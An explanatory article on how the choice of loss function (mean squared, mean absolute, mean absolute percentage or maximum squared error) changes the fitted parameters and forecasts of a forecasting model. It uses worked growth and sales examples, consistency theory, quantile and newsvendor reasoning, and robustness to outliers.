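# Choosing a loss function for fitting forecasting models: mean squared, mean absolute, mean absolute percentage and maximum squared error

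## What it means to fit a forecasting model, and what the loss function does

A forecasting model is a rule, usually one or more equations, for predicting future values of a quantity from what has already happened. A retailer might use one to estimate next month's demand, or a health ministry to project tuberculosis cases under a new treatment programme. Most such models have parameters, which are numbers the equations leave open, such as a growth rate or the share of patients who recover each month. The parameters need values before the model can produce a forecast, and these are usually chosen to bring the model's output as close as possible to past data.

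Fitting a forecasting model means finding the parameter values that bring its forecasts as close as possible to past data. A loss function defines "close" by turning all of the model's errors on that data into one number, which fitting makes as small as possible. Common loss functions include the mean squared error (MSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). The maximum squared error is less common and depends only on the largest error. Even with the same model and data, different loss functions can give different parameter values and therefore different forecasts.

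Epidemiologists, hydrologists and engineers often call fitting "calibration". Dankwa, Cavalli and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of transmission-dynamic infectious disease models*, use the word to mean choosing the value of at least one parameter so that the model's output agrees with data, published estimates or other evidence. Forecasters also use it to mean how well stated probabilities match what happens. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. From here on, calibration means fitting.

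Modellers often give little attention to the choice of loss. Dankwa and colleagues reviewed 419 models of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria published between 2018 and early 2024. The most common calibration method was least squares (fitting by squared error), used for 20% of the models. In another 5%, the modellers adjusted the parameters by hand. For 45% of the models, the publication either did not report the measure of fit or did not report it clearly enough for the reviewers to record it, so anyone trying to reproduce one of those models would have to guess the measure.

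### Residuals

Every loss function starts from the residual, which is the observed value minus the value that the model gives for it. If a shop sold 8 units in a month for which the model gives 10, the residual is −2. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, a chapter of a widely used forecasting textbook, subtracts in this order. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, subtracts the other way round, so a forecast above the actual demand produces a positive error. The choice affects only the sign, which all four losses ignore.

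The value a model gives for a past period depends on how the modeller runs it. In a one-step fit, the model predicts each value from the observed value just before it, so an error in one period does not carry over into the next. In a whole-path fit, which has its own difficulties, the model starts at the first value and runs forward on its own output.

One-step predictions of past data have an advantage over real forecasts because their parameters usually come from the whole data set, including values later than the one being predicted (University of New Mexico lecture slides, *Evaluating forecast accuracy*). Small residuals are therefore weak evidence of how well a model will forecast. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) quotes Hyndman, a statistician and co-author of the OTexts book, as saying, "A model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well." For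 example, a model with a separate growth factor for every past period reproduces any series of positive numbers exactly but has no factor for the next period.

### The four loss functions

A usable loss has to remove the sign of each residual before averaging. Otherwise, residuals of 2 and −2 average to zero, the same score as a perfect fit. Worse, a modeller trying to minimise the average could lower it without limit by raising the model's output further and further above the data.

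Write $y_t$ for the observed value in period $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the value that the model gives, and $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ for the residual. With $n$ residuals, the four losses are:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} e_t^2$$

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} |e_t|$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t} \frac{|e_t|}{|y_t|}$$

$$\text{Maximum squared error} = \max_t \; e_t^2$$

The MSE squares each residual, which removes its sign and makes a residual of 10 add a hundred times as much to the total as a residual of 1. If the errors are in dollars, the MSE is in squared dollars, so many people instead report its square root, the root mean squared error. Minimizing the root mean squared error or the sum of the squares gives the same parameters as minimizing the MSE.

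RealKM's *Optimization and Complexity*, an extract from a modelling textbook by Scott Fortmann-Roe and Gene Bellinger, describes squared error as probably the most widely used measure of fit, mainly because ordinary linear regression uses it and it makes the mathematics of that case much simpler. Wu and Liu (2014), in *A suggestion for computing objective function in model calibration*, suspected that modellers overuse it. They calibrated one hydrological and one biogeochemical model with several losses (which they call "objective functions"), and absolute error performed better than squared error. Two models are too few to support a general rule, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using squared error by default.

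A residual of 10 adds ten times as much to the MAE as a residual of 1. The MAE is in the units of the data and is easy to explain. An MAE of 15 means that the model misses by 15 units on average. As *Error measures* points out, that is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30.

The MAPE deals with this by dividing the size of each residual by the observed value. If the model predicts 10 and the observed value is 8, the error is 2/8, or 25%. If the model predicts 8 and the observed value is 10, the error is 2/10, or 20%, although both predictions miss by 2 units. The MAPE is undefined when an observed value is zero. Even so, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, a survey of such measures, found that most textbooks recommended it.

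The maximum squared error is the largest squared residual. The parameters that minimize it also minimize the largest absolute residual, so squaring doesn't change the fit. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) calls the absolute version the "maximum error" and notes its use in control, the branch of engineering that keeps machines and processes within limits, where the worst deviation matters more than the typical one. Statisticians also call the resulting fit the Chebyshev or minimax fit.

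### A growth example

Suppose that a new product sells 10, 20, 40, 80 and 80 units in its first five months. Sales doubled three times and then stopped growing. Take the simplest model of growth:

$$\text{next value} = g \times \text{this value}$$

The model has one parameter, $g$. A $g$ of 2 means sales double every month, and a $g$ of 1 means they stay constant. A one-step fit forecasts each month by multiplying the previous month's sales by $g$, so it multiplies 10, 20, 40 and 80 by $g$ and compares the results with 20, 40, 80 and 80. The first month has no earlier month to forecast it from, so five observations give four residuals.

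With $g = 1.5$, the model gives 15, 30, 60 and 120, and the residuals are 5, 10, 20 and −40. The MSE is (25 + 100 + 400 + 1600)/4, or about 531. The MAE is 75/4, or 18.75. The percentage errors are 25%, 25%, 25% and 50%, so the MAPE is 31.25%. The maximum squared error is 1600.

Now lower $g$ to 1.4. The residuals become 6, 12, 24 and −32. The MSE falls to 445, the MAE to 18.5 and the maximum squared error to 1024, but the MAPE rises to 32.5%. By three of the losses 1.4 is a better growth factor than 1.5, and by the MAPE it is a worse one. Fitting carries this comparison on until no change in $g$ lowers the chosen loss any further. The four losses lead to these four values:

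| Loss used for fitting | $g$ | Residuals | Forecasts for the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 1.247 | 7.5, 15.1, 30.1, −19.8 | 100, 124, 155 |
| MAE | 1.000 | 10, 20, 40, 0 | 80, 80, 80 |
| MAPE | 2.000 | 0, 0, 0, −80 | 160, 320, 640 |
| Maximum squared error | 1.333 | 6.7, 13.3, 26.7, −26.7 | 107, 142, 190 |

Three months after the last sales figure of 80, the highest forecast is eight times the lowest. With the same sales record and the same equation, a manager using the MAPE fit would order 640 units of stock for that month, and one using the MAE fit would order 80.

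The MAE fit matches the one step without growth, even though the other three steps were doublings and MAE has a reputation for ignoring outliers. This happens because that step, the last one, starts from 80, while the doublings start from smaller numbers.

Each of the four fits also has a score on the three losses that did not produce it:

| Fit | MSE | MAE | MAPE | Maximum squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
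| MSE fit ($g$ = 1.247) | 395 | 18.1 | 34.4% | 907 |
| MAE fit ($g$ = 1.000) | 525 | 17.5 | 37.5% | 1600 |
| MAPE fit ($g$ = 2.000) | 1600 | 20 | 25% | 6400 |
| Maximum fit ($g$ = 1.333) | 411 | 18.3 | 33.3% | 711 |

The lowest number in every column belongs to the fit that used that column's loss, because each fit is the value of $g$ that minimizes its own loss. The table therefore cannot be used to decide which fit is best. For example, if the squared-error fit has the lowest squared error of the four, that is not evidence that squared error is the best loss to use.

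Forecasters can also be misled when they compare models without specifying a loss. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) describes two models, one trained on absolute error and the other on squared error. When the quantity being forecast has a skewed distribution, the first model scores better on absolute error and the second scores better on squared error. The paper advises specifying the loss before ranking models.

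The size of the differences between scores in the table also matters. The MAE ranges only from 17.5 to 20, and changing $g$ from "no growth" to "doubling every month" raises it by about 14%. On these data, the MAE has a definite minimum, but it is only slightly lower than the scores for other values of $g$. Between the same two values, the maximum squared error differs by a factor of four and the MSE by a factor of three. Fitting returns a single number for the parameter whether its score is much lower than the alternatives or barely lower, so it is worth checking how much the score changes for nearby values.

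### Why the four fits lie so far apart

The model in the example is misspecified, meaning that no value of its parameter can reproduce the process behind the data. Sales doubled for three months and then stayed flat, and no single constant $g$ fits both. With $g = 2$ the model matches the first three steps exactly and overshoots the last by 80. With $g = 1$ it matches the last step and falls short on the other three. Any value in between is too low for the doublings and too high for the final month. The losses weight these errors differently, so they lead to different compromises.

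If sales had kept doubling, to 160 in the fifth month, all four losses would have given $g = 2$, because every residual is zero at that value. The fits stay close when the data are slightly irregular. For the series 10, 21, 40, 82, 160, which roughly doubles each month, the MSE fit is 1.968, the MAE and MAPE fits are both 1.951, and the maximum fit is 1.984. The forecasts three months ahead range from 1,189 to 1,249, a spread of 5%, whereas those in the original example differed by a factor of eight. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* similarly reports that the squared, absolute and maximum errors give similar straight lines on clean data, but that a single outlier makes the lines diverge.

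The choice among the four losses matters little when they give similar parameters. If the parameters differ widely, something in the data does not fit the model's form, and that mismatch is worth examining before choosing a loss. In the example, the month to examine is the last one. A modeller who knows that the market has filled up would replace the constant-growth model with one that levels off.

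Often no better model is available, or the simple one is worth keeping because people understand it. For such cases, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, treat a regression model as an approximation from the start and define a parameter as the value that minimizes the chosen loss over the population the data come from. The slope that minimizes squared error and the slope that minimizes absolute error are then two different quantities, and neither is a faulty estimate of the other. They write that choosing between them is not "a matter of right or wrong" and depends on considerations outside the fitting.

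Their test for misspecification also applies to the growth example. They call a fitted quantity well specified if it does not depend on which input values occur in the data. In the growth example, $g$ does depend on them, because every loss gives $g = 2$ when fitted to the first three steps alone, with inputs of 10, 20 and 40, and $g = 1$ when fitted to the last step alone, with an input of 80. Buja and colleagues assume independent observations and leave time series out of their theory, so their formal results do not carry over to a sales record, but the diagnosis of misspecification still applies.

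In the example, the MSE fit has an MAE of 18.1, close to the lowest possible 17.5, but the gap is small only by luck. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) proves that when the model is misspecified, a squared-error fit's average absolute distance from the true average response can be any number of times larger than that of the best fit the model allows. Two losses that are valid for the same target can also rank the same pair of forecasts in opposite orders when one of the forecasts comes from a misspecified model, a result of Patton's restated in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026).

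## Choosing which summary of the future the forecast should give

In the growth example, the four losses gave different forecasts because the model could not reproduce the data, but they can also do so when the model is correct. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every future value may have to report a single number, and the best number depends on the loss. The modeller therefore has to decide what that number should represent before choosing a loss.

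### One constant forecast for five months

Suppose that a shop sold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 units of a product in its last five months, and that the model forecasts the same number, $c$, for every month. Fitting the model means choosing $c$. Each row below is the best choice under one of the losses, with its score on all four:

| Forecast $c$ | MSE | MAE | MAPE | Maximum squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
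| 6 (best for MSE) | 50 | 5.6 | 184% | 196 |
| 3 (best for MAE) | 59 | 4.2 | 72% | 289 |
| 2 (best for MAPE) | 66 | 4.4 | 55% | 324 |
| 10.5 (best for maximum error) | 70.25 | 8.3 | 367% | 90.25 |

Minimizing the MSE gives 6, the mean of the five numbers. The MAE gives 3, the median, or the middle number when they are in order. The MAPE gives 2, because dividing by the observed value gives the most weight to the months with the smallest values. The maximum squared error gives 10.5, the midrange, which is halfway between the smallest and largest numbers.

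The result for the MSE follows from a little calculus. The slope of the MSE as $c$ changes is

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (y_t - c)^2 = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_t (y_t - c)$$

The slope is zero when the residuals add up to zero, which happens when $c$ is the mean of the data, here 30/5 = 6. The residuals are then −5, −4, −3, −2 and 14. For these data the MSE simplifies to $50 + (c - 6)^2$, so a forecast of 3 scores 50 + 9 = 59, as in the table. The 50 is the variance of the data, and no constant forecast can have a lower MSE.

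Counting observations is enough to show that the median minimizes the MAE. Raising $c$ from 2 to 3 moves it one unit further from the two months with sales of 1 and 2 and one unit closer to the three months with sales of 3, 4 and 20. The total absolute error falls by 3 − 2 = 1, and the MAE falls from 4.4 to 4.2. Raising $c$ from 3 to 4 moves it away from three months and towards two, so the MAE goes back up to 4.4. The MAE is lowest where as many observations lie above $c$ as below it. With an even number of observations, any value between the two middle ones minimizes the MAE, so the best forecast may not be unique.

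### Predictive distributions and consistent losses

The same reasoning applies to future values. A predictive distribution is the full set of possible future values with their probabilities. If next month's sales are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 20 units, the predictive distribution is those five values with a probability of one fifth each, and the scores in the table are the expected losses for next month. A point forecast is a single number that summarizes this distribution. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Error measures*, warns that a point forecast on its own gives "an illusion of certainty".

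Stephan Kolassa argued in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020) that the best summary depends on how the forecast will be scored. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, illustrates this with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The best forecast is about 4.5 for squared error, about 2.5 for absolute error and about 1 for percentage error. The forecaster in this example knows the distribution exactly, so these differences come only from the error measure. If the distribution is symmetric, the mean and the median are equal, so squared and absolute error have the same ideal forecast.

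Statisticians call a loss consistent for a summary, such as the mean, if reporting that summary always gives the lowest expected loss. In symbols, let $Y$ be the future value, $S(x, y)$ the loss when the forecast is $x$ and the outcome is $y$, and $t$ the summary. The loss is consistent if

$$\mathbb{E}[S(t, Y)] \le \mathbb{E}[S(x, Y)]$$

for every forecast $x$ and every predictive distribution under consideration. It is strictly consistent if only the summary itself reaches the minimum. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

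They are not the only such losses. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, brings together the results that identify the rest. Under mild conditions, a loss is consistent for the mean if and only if it is a Bregman function, which has the form

$$S(x, y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y - x)$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) and $\phi'$ is its slope. With $\phi(x) = x^2$, this works out to $(y - x)^2$, the squared error. To see why every smooth loss of this form leads to the mean, take the expected loss and find its slope as $x$ changes. Most of the terms cancel, leaving $\phi''(x)(x - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $Y$. Because $\phi$ is convex, $\phi''(x)$ is never negative, so the expected loss falls as $x$ approaches $\mu$ from below and rises once $x$ has passed it.

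Another Bregman function comes from $\phi(x) = -\log x$ and gives the loss $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$. It depends only on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast, so a forecast of 10 for an outcome of 20 has the same loss as a forecast of 1,000 for an outcome of 2,000. It looks more like a percentage error than a squared error, but it also gives a forecast of 6 for the five months of sales. Squared error and its constant multiples are the only Bregman functions that depend on the residual alone.

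The second result concerns quantiles. The 90% quantile of a distribution is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and the median is the 50% quantile. Write $\alpha$ for the chosen probability. A loss is consistent for the $\alpha$-quantile, again under mild conditions, if and only if it is generalized piecewise linear, meaning that it has the form

$$S(x, y) = \begin{cases} (1 - \alpha)\,(g(x) - g(y)) & \text{if } x \ge y \\ \alpha\,(g(y) - g(x)) & \text{if } x < y \end{cases}$$

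where $g$ is a function that never decreases. With $g(x) = x$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this is half the absolute error. With $g(x) = \log x$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, it is half the absolute error of the logarithms, which also gives the median, 3, for the five months.

Choosing the summary therefore narrows the choice of loss but doesn't settle it. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) see no obvious reason to prefer one consistent loss over the others. They prove that every loss consistent for the mean, or for a given quantile, is a weighted average of simple losses from one family, so a forecast that does better on each simple loss does better on all the consistent ones. If neither of two forecasts does better on every simple loss, two consistent losses can rank them in opposite orders, as in Patton's result.

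### Gneiting's simulation

A mismatch between the forecast and the loss can produce absurd rankings. Gneiting simulated a volatile daily asset value and scored three forecasters on 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts. Each day's value was the square of a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that changed daily, rose after large values and averaged 1 in the long run. The "statistician" knew each day's true variance, which equals the mean of the predictive distribution, and forecast it. The "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

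The last row of the table is for a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knew as much as the statistician but reported whichever number was best for the loss in each column. Relative error is like percentage error but divides by the forecast instead of the observed value. The table gives both as ratios, so 1.00 means 100%.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
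|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician had the best possible information but had the lowest error of the three forecasters only on squared error. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 versus 0.97) and a much lower percentage error, and the optimist had the lowest relative error.

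The statistician did poorly on absolute error because that loss rewards forecasting the median, not the mean. The square of a normal draw is usually small and occasionally very large, so its median is only 0.455 times its mean. The statistician therefore forecast more than twice the median every day, and had about as much absolute error as the pessimist, whose fixed forecast was far too low. Mr. Bayes forecast the median and scored 0.86, better than either. The percentage errors are enormous because some daily values were almost zero and the score divides by them. Under that loss Mr. Bayes forecast 0.0000000001 every day, which gives an error of 100% and is useless to anyone trading the asset.

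Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast should either disclose the loss in advance or name the summary they want. Organizations often do neither, or set targets that conflict. The US Census Bureau, for example, planned to grade its population estimates against the 2010 census on five measures, including the root mean squared error and the MAPE. A different summary minimizes each of these two, so, as Gneiting points out, no procedure could minimize both. Businesses tend to use a different loss from researchers. Gneiting found that squared error was the most common loss in the 2008 volumes of the academic journals he surveyed. In three surveys of businesses published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error and no more than 10% used squared error.

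Rostami-Tabar recommends first establishing what the forecast is for, then which summary that use requires, and only then choosing a loss consistent with that summary. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, a guide to the machine-learning library, gives similar advice and lists a matching loss for the mean, the median and other quantiles. If a model has inputs, such as price or season, the summary depends on their values. For example, fitting with squared error targets the mean of sales at a given price, and fitting with absolute error targets the median.

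### The mean, when forecasts must add up

The five months in the example had total sales of 30. Forecasting the mean, 6, for each month gives the correct total, 5 × 6 = 30, whereas forecasting the median, 3, gives only 5 × 3 = 15. A manager who budgets for the year, or orders raw material for all the shops together, needs the mean, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, which is not generally true of medians.

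*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through a case with two products. Each has the same skewed distribution of sales, with a mean of 2. The last three columns give the best forecast for the two products' total, which depends on whether their sales tend to rise and fall together:

| Loss | Best forecast for each product | Sum of the two | Total, if unrelated | Total, if they move together | Total, if they move oppositely |
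|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

Under squared error, the product forecasts add up to the best forecast of the total in every case. Under absolute error, their sum falls short by up to 12%, and under percentage error, the best forecast of the total can be more than twice their sum. The absolute-error forecasts would add up if the sales distributions were symmetric, but the distribution of daily sales for one item in one shop rarely is.

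This matters most to organizations that forecast at several levels at once. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest in which 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. The organizers added up each team's 30,490 product-store forecasts to get forecasts for departments, stores, states and the whole company. They scored the results with a measure based on squared errors because they wanted forecasts of average sales.

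Forecasts for individual shops don't always need to add up to the forecast for their total. A shop might use the 95% quantile of demand to decide how much to keep on the shelf. The 95% quantile of total demand over many shops is almost always smaller than the sum of the shops' own 95% quantiles, because the shops seldom all have an exceptional day at once, so a warehouse that stocked the sum would hold too much. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* therefore advises forecasters to decide whether they care more about a low MAE or MAPE or about forecasts that add up, since they are unlikely to get both.

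### The median, when the typical case matters

The mean can be a poor description of any single case. Suppose the five numbers are delivery times in days. A customer told "six days", the mean, will get the parcel sooner four times out of five, and the fifth time will wait more than three times as long. The median, "three days", is a better answer for a customer who wants to know how long a delivery usually takes, because as many parcels arrive earlier as later. Replacing the 20 with 200 would leave the median at 3 but raise the mean to 42. But the median hides the risk of a very long wait, so a customer with a deadline needs a high quantile instead.

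The median stops being useful when most of the observations are zero, which is common for slow-selling goods. Suppose an item sells 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5 units on five days. The median is zero. A forecast of zero has an MAE of 10/5 = 2, and a forecast of 2, the mean, has a higher MAE of 12/5 = 2.4. Each one-unit increase in the forecast from 0 to 5 moves it further from the sales on three days and closer to the sales on two, so the MAE rises. The MSE is lower for the mean, at 6, than for the zero forecast, at 10.

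Modern Forecasting's blog post *Are you sure you're precise?* shows the same reversal on simulated data. Each of the 150 simulated values had a 60% chance of being zero and otherwise came from a normal distribution with a mean of 30. The post compared two forecasts of the last 50 values, the average of the first 100 and a constant zero. The zero forecast had the lower MAE, 12.40 against 15.44, but the higher MSE, 418 against 265.

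The MAE-optimal forecast can be zero even when average sales are not tiny. *Error measures* considers demand that follows the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with averages of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. The median is zero in all three cases. A retailer with 1,000 shops that each sell 0.6 units on average would sell about 600 units in a period, but the MAE-optimal forecasts for the shops would add up to zero. Some popular measures divide the MAE by a constant to compare products, but this does not change which forecast minimizes it. One reason Makridakis and colleagues gave for not scoring the M5 competition on absolute errors was that many of its series consisted largely of zeros, so such a score would have favoured forecasts close to zero.

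Zero is still the right forecast of how many units one shop will sell tomorrow if the aim is the smallest expected absolute error. But few business decisions depend on that aim, and a shop that used the forecast to set its stock level would have no units to sell.

### Another quantile, when one kind of error costs more

Stocking decisions usually call for a quantile other than the median because running out and having stock left over cost different amounts. Suppose the same five equally likely sales figures are the possible demand next month, each unsold unit costs the shop \$1, and each missed sale costs it \$3 in lost profit. The shop should order one more unit as long as the expected profit from selling it exceeds the expected cost of being left with it. The fourth unit sells if demand is 4 or 20, which has a probability of 2/5. Its expected profit is 2/5 × \$3 = \$1.20 and its expected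 cost is 3/5 × \$1 = \$0.60, so it is worth ordering. The fifth unit sells only if demand is 20. Its expected profit is \$0.60 and its expected cost is \$0.80, so the shop should stop at four.

The average costs agree. They are \$11.40 for an order of 3, \$10.80 for 4, \$11.00 for 5 and \$11.20 for 6, the mean. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Its general solution is to order the quantile given by

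$$\alpha = \frac{\text{cost of being one unit short}}{\text{cost of being one unit short} + \text{cost of being one unit over}}$$

which is 3/(3 + 1) = 75% here. The 75% quantile of the five figures is 4, because demand is 4 or less with a probability of 80% and 3 or less with a probability of only 60%. If a missed sale cost \$9 instead, $\alpha$ would be 90% and the shop should order 20.

To fit a model that forecasts this quantile directly, the modeller minimizes the quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss. It is the generalized piecewise linear loss with $g(x) = x$:

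$$S(x, y) = \begin{cases} (1 - \alpha)\,(x - y) & \text{if } x \ge y \\ \alpha\,(y - x) & \text{if } x < y \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0.75$, the quantile loss is 0.25 for each unit the forecast is above the outcome and 0.75 for each unit it is below. These are the shop's costs divided by four, so the forecast with the lowest expected quantile loss is also the order with the lowest expected cost.

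*Choice under uncertainty* gives an example in which the costs are much further apart. A baker makes bagels for \$0.10 and sells them for \$1.50, so a missed sale costs \$1.40 and an unsold bagel costs \$0.10. That gives an $\alpha$ of about 93%. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should make 618 bagels. Squared and absolute error would both lead to 500, because the mean and the median are the same. The hard part in practice is estimating the cost of a shortage, because a disappointed customer may buy a substitute or may never come back.

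Quantiles also suit decisions unrelated to stock. In an example from scikit-learn, a network provider has promised customers that on at least 99% of days no interruption will last longer than a minute. To know when to add capacity, the provider needs a forecast of the 99% quantile of each day's longest interruption. Ehm and colleagues give the example of a bettor who stakes \$1 and receives \$4 if the outcome exceeds some threshold. The bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one in four, that is, if the bettor's 75% quantile lies above the threshold.

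### Why the maximum error falls outside this theory

Some summaries have no strictly consistent loss. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, a common measure of financial risk that averages the outcomes beyond a given quantile. The midrange, which minimizes the maximum squared error in the five-month example, also has no strictly consistent loss.

The MSE, MAE and MAPE are averages over cases, so with many cases they approach the expected loss under the predictive distribution. The maximum squared error does not, because it is not an average.

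No score averaged over individual cases can replace the maximum squared error when the forecast should be the midrange. Suppose that sales next month will be either 1 or 20 units. The midrange is 10.5 whatever the two probabilities are, as long as neither is zero. If a score were consistent for the midrange, a forecast of 10.5 would have to do at least as well on average as a forecast of 1, even when the chance of 20 units was one in a billion. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the outcome of 20 stops contributing to the average, so 10.5 would have to score at least as well as 1 when sales are 1. But if sales are certain to be 1, the midrange is 1, so a strictly consistent score would have to rate a forecast of 1 above 10.5, which is a contradiction.

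Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a related result for the extreme tail of a distribution, where values are very large and very rare. Tail properties, such as how quickly the probabilities fall toward zero, cannot be the unique minimizer of any expected score. Their theorem does not deal with fitting by the worst error, but it shows that the midrange is not the only summary with this difficulty.

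A modeller who fits with the maximum squared error has to justify it by the harm the single largest error would do, as in control engineering, and cannot justify it as a way of forecasting the mean, the median or another quantile.

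## Dealing with outliers

An outlier is an observation far from the pattern of the others. It may be a mistake, such as an extra zero, or a real event, such as a flood. In the monthly sales 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the outlier is 20. Mistyping the 20 as 200 would raise the mean from 6 to 42 but leave the median at 3.

### Why one point can move a squared-error fit

Each observation pulls the forecast towards itself, and the fit settles where the upward and downward pulls balance. Under squared error, the strength of a pull is proportional to the residual. If the monthly values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the pulls on a constant forecast balance at 6. The four ordinary months pull down with strengths of 5, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 14, and the 20 pulls up with a strength of 14. If the 20 is replaced with 200, the upward pull at 6 becomes 194, and the forecast rises to 42, where the pulls balance at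 158 in each direction.

Under absolute error, moving the forecast one unit closer to an observation reduces that observation's error by one unit, however far away it is. If two months are above 3 and two are below, a forecast of 3 therefore minimizes the total absolute error, whether the highest month is 20 or 200.

*Mean absolute error and root mean square error* gives an identity that locates this sensitivity in the score itself:

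$$\text{MSE} = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{variance of the absolute errors}$$

At a forecast of 6, the absolute errors are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 14. Their mean is 5.6 and their variance is 18.64. The MSE is the square of this mean plus the variance, 5.6² + 18.64 = 50. The variance is large when one error is much bigger than the rest, so the MSE penalizes uneven errors as well as large ones.

### Influence and breakdown point

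Influence is how far one point can move an estimate. Stanford University's *Robustness of Estimators* (2016) measures it by adding one observation, $x$, to a sample and recording how the estimate changes. Adding $x$ to the five months changes the mean by $(x - 6)/6$. A sixth month of 20 raises the mean by 2.3 and a sixth month of 200 raises it by 32.3, and the change grows without limit as $x$ increases. The median moves from 3 to 3.5 if $x$ is 4 or more and to 2.5 if $x$ is 2 or less, so it never moves by more than half a unit.

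The formal version applies to a whole distribution. Take a distribution $F$ and an estimate $T$, such as the mean. Replace a small share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution with the single value $x$ and call the result $F_\varepsilon$. The influence function, which *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) defines as a derivative, is the rate at which the estimate changes as the share grows from zero:

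$$\text{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T(F_\varepsilon) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

If a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is replaced by bad data at $x$, the mean moves from $\mu$ to $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon x$. Its influence function is therefore $x - \mu$, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from $\mu$. Bad data above the median $m$ move it up past about $\varepsilon/2$ of the original probability, a distance of about $\varepsilon/(2f(m))$, where $f(m)$ is the density at the median. The median's influence function is therefore $1/(2f(m))$ for any $x$ above $m$ and $-1/(2f(m))$ for any $x$ below it.

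An estimate's breakdown point is the largest share of the data that can be bad without being able to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is zero, because one bad value is enough. *Robust estimators* gives the median's breakdown point as tending to 50% as the sample grows. For the five months it is two out of five. Replacing the 4 and the 20 with a million each leaves the median at 3, but replacing the 3 as well makes it a million. No estimate that shifts along with the data can have a breakdown point above 50%, because a majority of bad values can't be told apart from the pattern.

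The median can move a long way even though its breakdown point is 50%. Replacing the 1 and the 2 with 1,000 each raises it from 3 to 20, which is still within the range of the good data. Lecture notes by the statistician Loh prove that no comparable estimate has a smaller worst-case bias when the good data come from a symmetric distribution with one peak. If 10% of the data are bad and the rest are normally distributed, the median of a large sample shifts by at most about 0.14 standard deviations.

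These guarantees apply to a constant forecast. In a model with inputs, an outlying input can still distort an absolute-error fit, as the last step did in the growth example.

### The noise that each loss assumes

Probability theory offers a way to choose between the two losses. Suppose that each observation is the model's value plus random noise, and that the noise is independent across periods. Maximum likelihood is the method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and the parameters it gives depend on the distribution of the noise.

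If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the probability density of the data is

$$\log L = -n\log(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t e_t^2$$

The parameters of the forecasting model appear only in the sum of squares, so maximizing the likelihood means minimizing the MSE. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and its density falls off with the size of the error instead of its square. With scale $b$, the result is

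$$\log L = -n\log(2b) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_t |e_t|$$

Maximizing this means minimizing the MAE. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, works through both derivations.

Normal and Laplace distributions differ most in how often they produce large errors. An error of more than five standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million observations under normal noise, but about once in 1,200 under Laplace noise with the same standard deviation. A squared-error fit bends towards an outlier because such a large residual is almost impossible under normal noise, so parameters that shrink it look far more probable. Under Laplace noise, the same residual is unusual but plausible.

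*Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* (Hodson, 2022) describes how the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error is the best choice for normal errors. He let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote to Fisher's paper saying that absolute error often did better in practice because observations usually include some outliers.

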